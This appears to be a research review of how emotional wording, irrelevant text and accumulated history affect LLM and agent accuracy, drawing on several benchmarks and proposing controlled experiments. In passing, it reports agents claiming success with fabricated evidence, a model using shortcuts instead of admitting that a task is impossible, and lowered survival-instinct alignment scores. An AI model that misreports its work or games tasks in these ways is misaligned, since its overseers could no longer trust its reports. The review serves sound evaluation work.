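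On these questions, emotional wording hurt direct answers more than step-by-step answers. Eleven of the twelve open models lost more accuracy when they gave only a letter. Emotional wording multiplied the odds of error by about 1.46 for letter-only answers and 1.36 for step-by-step answers. The twelve models answered the same 200 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be. It is still the clearest evidence on emotional wording and direct answers, and it goes against the pattern of distracting prompts hurting written reasoning more. The frontier models add little evidence because some of them, such as o3, reason before they reply even when the user wants only a letter.

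### Misreadings in the traces

If rumination caused the errors, the traces should contain repeated references to the emotional theme. Dokme and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,866 failures in which one of four small models had solved the original arithmetic problem but not its emotional version. The table shows the shares of these failures in three of the categories, along with the results for failures on other versions.

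| Type of failure | Emotional (%) | Neutralised (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a condition of the problem | 49.0 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 37.7 |
| Attention drawn away from key quantities | 30.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 4.5 |
| Stops too early | 8.6 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 6.7 |

The researchers emphasise that lost attention was 6.7 times as common in failures on the emotional problems as in failures on the original ones. But it was also three to four times as common in failures on the neutralised and paraphrased versions, which contain no emotional language, so its share of the emotional failures was only about twice its share of those. Even this difference may be overstated, because the classifying model's input showed which problems were emotional, and the model may have attributed errors with other causes to the emotion.

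Many of the 1,866 failures also had little to do with emotion. Judging by the four models' accuracies, emotional wording produced only about 570 more wrong answers than the original wording, so it must also have turned about 1,300 wrong answers into right ones. Any rewording changes some answers in both directions, and this may explain most of the classified failures.

The examples in the paper are misreadings. In a problem about three 10-ounce bags of sweets, the version reworded to express surprise describes them as "3 gigantic bags", and Llama-3.1-8B calculates the number of sweets in only one of them. It does not comment on the surprise, so an emotional word can evidently contribute to an error without the model dwelling on it.

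Telling models to ignore the emotional language did not reliably help. It cut Mistral Small's accuracy loss from 2.3 points to 0.1 but raised Qwen-2.5-3B's from 2.4 to 4.9. Five of the eight models tested lost more accuracy with the instruction than without it. This may be because the instruction draws more attention to the wording, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Differences before any writing

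Emotional wording changes a model's internal state before it writes anything. Dokme and colleagues recorded the last layer's state in four small models as they read each problem, and averaged it over the whole text. They then measured the cosine distance between the states for the original and each rewritten version, which is 0 when the states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.26 for emotional versions, depending on the emotion, compared with 0.07 for neutralised versions and 0.04 for paraphrases. A simple classifier could also identify the emotional versions from the internal state almost perfectly.

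This difference could affect a direct answer as much as a written one, which fits the results on the science questions. But any change in wording should change a network's internal state, without necessarily impairing its reasoning. Disgust and fear caused the largest shifts in internal state and the largest losses in accuracy. The other emotions don't follow this pattern, because joy shifted the state more than sadness did but lowered accuracy less than half as much.

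Other work also finds internal representations of emotion. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude's internal state has dimensions for how positive and how intense an emotion is. Such dimensions would help a model understand a novel or an angry customer. Their existence does not show that a threat lowers accuracy, or that it does so through the reasoning trace.

### Models that write about their own failure

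Some models do return repeatedly to an emotional theme. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and rejected their answers over several turns. In the longest version, the user said seven times, in neutral language, that the answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the negative emotion in each model response from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. A second AI model rated 260 of the responses, and its scores were within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's in 78% of cases.

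Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B contained high negative emotion. The model's average rating for negative emotion rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one reply, it apologised for an "absolutely abysmal performance" and wrote that it was "failing spectacularly". Its most extreme replies broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent.

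The rate was below 1% for models outside these two families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote no more than the occasional "argh". Such outbursts are therefore unlikely to explain Roger's results with Claude models, although he used older versions and real threats rather than repeated rejection.

Part of the difference comes from training. The training that turns models into assistants increased Gemma's expressions of distress and reduced those of Qwen and OLMo. Further training on 280 pairs of frustrated and calm replies cut Gemma's rate of high negative emotion from 35% to 0.3% across all the tasks.

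The experiment did not measure whether distress lowers accuracy, because the puzzles were impossible and even a calm solver would have failed them. The researchers also compared the ordinary and calmed versions of Gemma on standard tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, and the calmed version did no worse. This shows that the training did no damage, but the tests included no history of rejections to provoke distress, so they could not measure its effect on accuracy.

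The experiment does show that emotional text tends to persist once a model has written it. The researchers took extremely frustrated replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had several models continue them. Even the calmed version of Gemma wrote highly negative text in 38% of its continuations, and no model recovered consistently. This resembles the earlier finding that models often continue irrelevant reasoning that an experimenter puts at the start of their trace. If a model began to ruminate, this tendency could keep it ruminating.

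According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 also identified signs of distress in both the model's text and its internal state in specific cases of conflicted reasoning. There, too, the distress could be a result of the model's difficulties rather than a cause of them.

### Emotions and choices in thinking mode

The closest thing to an asymmetry for emotions comes from decisions with no right answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose, for example, between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. To introduce emotions, they either told the model to pretend to be a person who felt afraid or angry, or left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern associated with the emotion to the network's internal state.

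With thinking on and no added emotion, Qwen3-4B took the gamble almost exactly when it was worth more on average than the guaranteed sum. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. Changing the model's internal state had a milder effect, and it still gambled more often when the odds were better. With thinking off, models' choices often depended little on the gamble's value. The researchers conclude that thinking makes a model's choices more rational but also more sensitive to emotion.

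However, the first method is not a distraction, because a model told to act afraid is following its instructions when it avoids a gamble. In one trace, the model had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three or five. It correctly calculated that the second option saves 3.5 lives on average, and even its worst outcome is better than saving one. After going back and forth, the model wrote that the user had told it to pretend to be afraid, so its answer should reflect that, and it chose to save one life.

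In that trace, a reference to fear leads directly to a worse choice, which is closer to rumination than anything in the arithmetic problems. A threat in an ordinary prompt, however, doesn't come with an instruction to let it affect the answer, so the model would have to decide to do that by itself.

Emotional wording can also change behaviour with thinking off. Usman gave a very small Qwen model coding tasks with impossible requirements, then sent a follow-up message in one of eight tones. After a calm message, 7 of 20 final replies acknowledged that the task was impossible, and none used shortcut language. After a pressuring message, no reply acknowledged it, and 11 used shortcut language.

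However, the pressure message also stated that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm one asked for the most truthful answer. A threat to cut the project had a weaker effect, with 2 replies acknowledging the problem and 2 using the language of shortcuts. With 20 conversations per tone, these differences from the calm condition could be due to chance.

### Going round in circles

The most striking example of apparent rumination comes from Tak and colleagues' second method. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and added a strong pattern for fear to its internal state. The model wrote that it was shaking, denied it, and repeatedly asked what the question was. It said the user was writing "in a way that's making me panic", although the prompt was calm. It also misquoted the prompt by repeating one of the prompt's sentences three times.

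This shows that a fearful internal state can produce a trace full of fear and confusion. But the researchers created that state artificially, at a strength near the top of the range they recommend for this model, and such a large change might disrupt its writing in other ways. A threat in the prompt may have a much weaker effect.

The model also repeated itself without any added emotion. On the same question, the ordinary version repeatedly wrote that it did not know the interest rate, and finally answered that it was indifferent. When it had to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote at length about whether an AI can have preferences and kept switching between the larger sum and "Indifferent".

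*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examines this kind of repetition in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and calls it rumination, though it has nothing to do with emotion. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 quickly got the right total of 3, then rechecked several times whether "half that much" could mean something else, getting 3 each time. In a harder problem about seating eight people at a round table, it found the right answer of 720 early on, then got 240 and 480 by two other methods and kept comparing the answers.

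The researchers measured repetition by counting how often five-word sequences recurred in a trace. On mathematics problems, the rate rose with difficulty, so a repetitive trace that ends in a wrong answer may only be a sign of a hard problem. To detect emotional rumination, an experimenter would need to compare traces for the same problem with and without the threat, and count returns to the threat separately from further checks of the solution.

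### Gemini's "panic" in Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes the best-known case in which emotional repetition seemed to accompany worse reasoning. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a video game in which the player's team of creatures explores dungeons and fights battles. When the team's health was low, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it needed to heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning appeared to get worse during these periods; for example, it stopped using a tool that plans routes through the game's maps. This happened often enough that people watching the game online noticed.

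The report calls this simulated panic and describes the decline as a visible pattern, but doesn't measure it. Low health may also coincide with difficult parts of the game, where the model would make more mistakes anyway. Low health is also relevant to the task, unlike a threat unrelated to the question. A good player would think about it too, though perhaps less often, and would still want the shortest way out.

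The agent's memory could make any such fixation last. The software kept the model's recent actions in its context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and stored the summaries. If the model wrote about an urgent need to escape, the summary could include it and influence what the model did next.

False beliefs did persist in this way. In a later remake of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard, but the original game has no tea. The model confused the two versions and spent many hours searching for the tea. Google calls this "context poisoning" because false statements had spread through the model's goals and summaries and took a long time to correct. Misleading information can explain this without emotion, and the repeated thoughts about healing may have persisted for the same reason.

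### Connecting the trace to the error

These studies support separate parts of the rumination hypothesis. Emotional rewriting lowers the accuracy of small models, some models write about distress after repeated failure, and such text tends to continue once it is in the context. None of the studies shows a model failing a problem it could otherwise solve because its written reasoning kept returning to a threat. The best comparison with direct answers, on the science questions, even suggests that emotional wording lowers accuracy mainly while the model reads the prompt.

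The two versions of Gemma could be used to look for the missing connection. An experimenter could reject both versions' answers several times, then give them solvable problems on which they either reason in writing or are made to answer directly. If rumination lowers accuracy, the ordinary version should lose more accuracy than the calmed one when reasoning in writing, but about the same amount when answering directly. Removing the sentences about failure from the ordinary version's traces before it continues should also restore some of the lost accuracy. If it doesn't, those sentences are probably a symptom of the difficulty rather than its cause.

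## Testing agents that reason at length

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or running code. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses the next action. A distraction that enters the context early can therefore affect every later step, rather than just one answer as in question answering.

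### How the history affects later steps

An agent's context begins with a system prompt, and any threat or stray sentence in that prompt stays in the context for the whole run. The agent then accumulates tool results, including records irrelevant to the task, as well as failed actions and their error messages. Even an agent that chooses every action without reasoning builds up a history that works much like a reasoning trace.

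In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records one at a time, with its thinking block closed in advance. For each record, it wrote a single line containing a running count of the records, the sum of two numbers and a few copied details. Without added text, the count was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong at some point in all 20 runs, while the sums were about as accurate as without it.

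The count was vulnerable to errors because the model took it from its own previous line. When Serval raised one count in the history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder before each later record corrected the count within two steps. A test of single records would have missed this problem, because each record was easy and the harm appeared only when the model built on its earlier answers.

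Reasoning can protect a model against wrong answers earlier in a conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn, then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. When models answered without thinking, their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with thinking on were unaffected, perhaps because their traces did not refer back to the earlier answers. Wrong sums mislead models rather than just distract them, but the difference between reasoning and direct answers here is the reverse of the one in Roger's threat experiment.

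Long runs also fail more often simply because they have more steps. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, and the repairs are independent, it should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that a benchmark should compare actual success with such a prediction. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the run itself may be making later repairs harder. They cite a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of software bugs when they started each fix from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Some of that gap comes from code the agents had already damaged, which deleting text from their context would not repair.

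In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. To isolate the effect of the text, they inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns with the same number of tokens, then let the model continue. The household's state and the number of remaining actions were the same in every version. The ranges in the table cover insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through the run.

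| Turns inserted | Loss with failed actions (points) | Loss with neutral turns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 4.7 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 to 6.0 | 3.0 to 3.8 |
| 3 | 8.2 to 8.8 | 5.6 to 5.9 |

With three turns, neutral text alone accounted for about two thirds of the loss. Without the neutral condition, the researchers would have blamed all of it on the errors. The raw association between errors and failure is even more misleading, because hard tasks also cause more errors. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when the history contained no errors and 6.7% when errors filled at least 40% of it.

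### NoisyBench

NoisyBench, the benchmark in *Lost in the Noise*, covers a broader range of tasks, drawn from eleven datasets in four areas: answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social bias), and customer service with tools. Each of its 2,766 examples appears in four settings: clean, with random documents, with random chat history, and with text that resembles the question but does not help answer it. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. The ordinary means are calculated from its eleven scores.

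| Added text | Published average | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| Question-like text | 48.0 | 57.0 |

The published average is a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

The harmonic mean gives low scores a lot of weight. For scores of 90 and 10, it is 18, while the ordinary mean is 50. This explains much of the benchmark's most dramatic result, an 80.6% drop for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The model's score on the retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled its harmonic mean down to 6.3. Its ordinary mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

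The scoring rules also affect the size of the losses. On several datasets, a question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right. On the customer-service tasks, all of a set number of attempts must succeed. If a distraction lowers a model's success rate per attempt from 90% to 80%, and attempts are independent, the score for at least one success in eight stays at almost 100%, while the score for four successes in four falls from 66% to 41%. Gemini's loss per attempt could therefore be larger than its small drop on competition mathematics, from 87.7 to 83.2 with question-like text, and is probably smaller than its drop on retail tasks, from 74.8 to 25.2.

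Length may explain some of the losses, since most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens, but random documents of similar scale lowered Gemini's score by only 7 points, compared with about 30 for question-like text. A more serious concern is that some of the question-like text may be relevant to the problems. The text for the retrieval tasks came from the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the answer, and AI checks then removed 2.7% of the examples. A similar check rejected most of the added clauses in the rerun of GSM-NoOp, so a few ambiguous texts may remain here.

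The paper also claims that random text can make models misaligned, and its results give this some support. Random chat history lowered Gemini's score on questions about survival instinct from 84.4 to 53.7. The paper also cites a drop from 94.0 to 60.5 in Gemini's score on a test of social bias, but that drop occurred with question-like text, and the score with random documents was still 90.0.

When the researchers gave the models an agent workflow with document search and a calculator, the models did better than they had without it on clean input, but worse with each of the three kinds of added text. The researchers suggest that the agents relied too heavily on tool results, carried mistakes from one step to the next, and ran more searches, which brought in more irrelevant text. They did not test these explanations separately.

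The paper's findings on similarity, trace length and attention are consistent with topic drift. Without distractions, longer attempts at the same question were more accurate on the retail tasks and one of the retrieval datasets, but less accurate on the other two datasets. With question-like distractions, longer attempts were less accurate on all four. Confused attempts may run longer, but the change on the first two datasets shows that distraction can reverse the benefit of longer reasoning.

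The researchers then tried to remove this weakness through training. They rewarded models for answering correctly and for using a marked part of the reasoning trace to quote or paraphrase the useful information. Another AI model compared that part with a reference. The table shows the harmonic means with question-like text.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on example answers | Rewarded for right answers | Also rewarded for finding useful information |
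|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added only about 2 points for each model, though distracted reasoning also became less common during training. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 38.1 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores behind the 55.5 is 44.6.

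NoisyBench can show that a high score on clean input overstates how well a model will do in use. But all seven models reasoned in writing, so it doesn't test whether distracting prompts hurt written reasoning more than direct answers.

### Agents with thinking on and off

In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the asymmetry in agents. They disturbed the user's messages or the tools' results in existing agent benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable, and ran each task four times. They tested several models with thinking both on and off. The table shows the success rates on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with disturbed tool results. The asymmetries are calculated from these rates.

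| Model | Off, clean (%) | Off, disturbed (%) | On, clean (%) | On, disturbed (%) | Asymmetry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 | 31 | 58 | 31 | +2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57 | 34 | 87 | 56 | +8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 62 | 42 | 70 | 49 | +1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 74 | 48 | 75 | 56 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 41 | 69 | 46 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 48 | 73 | 57 | −7 |

The average asymmetry is −0.7 points. With disturbed user messages it is +0.7, and no model's asymmetry exceeds 3 points in either direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking models were less robust in most scenarios, and they describe traces in which the models treated the disturbance as a meaningful signal and built elaborate arguments on it. That conclusion rests on a comparison between two groups of partly different models. Comparing each model with itself shows no consistent pattern on this benchmark.

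Much of the disturbance also came from problems other than distraction, such as failed tool calls and false results. The failed calls did the most damage, while redundant text was among the milder problems.

The agents with thinking off still reasoned in writing rather than answering directly. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents with reasoning disabled do more of their interpretation of tool results in visible text. Enabling reasoning moves much of that interpretation into the reasoning trace.

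Turning thinking off made five of the six models less successful on the disturbed tasks and did not improve the sixth. It can also make an agent less likely to use its tools. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 24% of the tasks in one data-analysis benchmark without using any tool when its reasoning was off, compared with 3% at high reasoning effort. An agent that doesn't look at the data avoids any distractions in it, but is likely to answer incorrectly. More reasoning also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 55% to 100% in the basic setting and from 10% to 90% in a harder one.

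More reasoning can still do harm when it uses up a limited number of steps. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, tested ten models at low and high reasoning effort. High effort helped five of them and made no clear difference to four. It cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%, because the model got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps. Models that wrote more reasoning did worse than those that wrote less, even though raising a single model's effort usually helped or made no clear difference. A comparison across models would therefore have suggested low effort, which was the wrong setting for the five models that high effort helped.

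### A test with nine conditions

A proper test of whether distractions hurt agents' written reasoning more than their direct answers would combine controls that these experiments used separately. Suppose an agent has to calculate a refund for a customer who returns items that cost $25 and $40. The store keeps a 10% restocking fee, so the refund is $58.50. In the distracting version, the tool result that lists these items also contains a record of another customer's $32 return. The neutral version replaces that record with a warehouse notice that has the same number of tokens and no prices.

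The experimenter writes 400 tasks like this one and gives the agent three versions of each, one with a clean tool result, one with the neutral notice and one with the distraction. The agent answers each version in three modes. In the direct mode, the experimenter forces an immediate answer by starting the reply with "The refund is $". In the fixed-budget mode, the agent reasons for 500 tokens before the experimenter adds the same opening. In the third mode, the agent reasons for as long as it likes. The agent runs every combination of task, version and mode five times. The results in the table are invented.

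| Mode | Clean (%) | Neutral notice (%) | Distraction (%) | Distraction cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | 52 | 50 | 47 | 5 |
| 500 tokens of reasoning | 80 | 78 | 70 | 10 |
| Free reasoning | 88 | 85 | 73 | 15 |

The distraction lowers the agent's accuracy by 15 points when it reasons freely and by 5 points when it is forced to answer directly, a difference of 10 points. The length of the added text explains little of this difference, which is still 9 points when the baseline is the neutral notice instead of the clean result. Free reasoning also suffers more when the effect is measured in odds, because the distraction multiplies the odds of error by 2.7 with free reasoning and by 1.2 with forced answers. The agent should still reason, because it gets 73% of the distracted tasks right that way and only 47% when it answers directly.

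Token counts help identify the mechanism. If the free traces grow from 900 tokens to 1,600 with the distraction, topic drift is a plausible cause. If they shrink to 500, the model is probably checking its work less.

Running each of the 400 tasks five times shows how often the agent fails on a given task, but the 2,000 runs are not equivalent to 2,000 independent tasks. Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the margin of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all of each task's runs together.

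The experimenter also labels each trace for whether it mentions the $32, uses the number in the calculation, and later corrects the mistake. Suppose that 540 of the 2,000 free traces with the distraction end in a wrong refund. Suppose also that 320 of the 2,000 use the $32 without correcting the mistake, and that 308 of those 320 end in a wrong refund. The other 1,680 traces then have an error rate of 14%, about the same as with the neutral notice. Derailment would then account for nearly all the harm beyond the effect of length. To check whether the $32 caused these errors, the experimenter can cut the 308 traces just before they first use it, replace the record with the neutral notice, and let the model continue.

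The same design can test the effect of a threat in the system prompt, with an equally long sentence about office hours as the neutral text. Neither Roger's experiment nor the much larger one by Joshi and colleagues found that threats made models more accurate. A developer who adds a threat to an agent's system prompt therefore risks harming its performance at every step, for a benefit that no controlled test has demonstrated.

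### Restarting a long run

Over a long run, early differences lead an agent into different situations, so comparing whole runs can't show which step the distraction spoiled. The experimenter can instead save the agent's context and environment at several points and restart from each in three ways, with the distraction kept in the history, replaced by neutral text of the same length, or removed. All three restarts need the same environment and the same number of remaining steps. If success improves when neutral text replaces the distraction, the distraction's content was harmful. Any further improvement when the text is removed comes from the shorter context.

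The restarts should cover different stages of the run. AgentNoiseBench found that disturbances in the middle did the most damage to most models, whereas in single reasoning traces, early changes did more harm than late ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left at the end.

Removing the original distraction may not be enough, because anything the agent has written about it, such as that the customer returned a $32 item, is also part of the history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an assistant's early misreading of a task can persist after the user has supplied enough information to correct it, and cites evidence that leaving out the assistant's earlier messages recovers much of the lost accuracy. A fourth restart could therefore also remove the agent's statements about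 the distraction. If the agent has already paid the wrong refund, the experimenter has to restart from before the payment.

Evaluators should label recovery by checking the state of the environment, because an agent's own report can be false. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 26% of failed runs by coding agents included claims of success backed by fake evidence.

These restarts test a cause, and they don't show that developers should delete old context in general. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports that an agent filling in expense forms did better when it saw only its last five tool calls, because older results described forms that had since changed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite on tasks such as tracking account balances, where shortening the history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Most of the models in that study were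 small or old, however. The results probably differ because an expense form shows its current state, so the agent doesn't need the old text, while an account balance depends on every earlier transaction.

### When no direct answer is available

When users cannot turn off a model's thinking, an experimenter can still test the model at several effort settings, record the thinking tokens at each, and see whether distraction does more harm as the amount of reasoning increases. The lowest setting is not a direct answer and should not be reported as one. To measure how much more distraction hurts written reasoning than direct answers, the experimenter needs a model that can be made to answer without thinking first.

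For many agent tasks, such as writing a program, no model can give a meaningful direct answer. When an agent has to search for information, it can't know the answer before it acts. In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and can see each link only after inspecting the one before.

The model can still give its next action as a direct answer, however, even when the whole task has none. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) replaces one tool result in a τ²-bench run, keeps everything else the same, and measures the probability the model gives each possible next action, either a call to one of 16 tools or a reply to the user. An experimenter could instead add an irrelevant record to the result and compare the probabilities with and without it, once before the model reasons and once after. This requires access to the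 model's probabilities, and it covers only the choice of tool. The details of a tool call, such as a search query or code, can be long enough to contain reasoning.

An agent that can judge a proposed action correctly may still fail when it has to investigate and act for itself. In *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents judged whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action without having to investigate. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, judged correctly in 97.7% of these cases, but it succeeded on only 60% to 66% of tasks where it had to gather the evidence and then act or hold back. The two sets contained different cases, so the gap does not precisely measure how much interaction lowers performance. But many of the failures came from agents that acted too early or stopped investigating too soon, and a test that supplies all the evidence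 and requires only one answer cannot detect either mistake. Such a direct-answer test would also miss any harm a distraction does by leading an agent to search in the wrong place.
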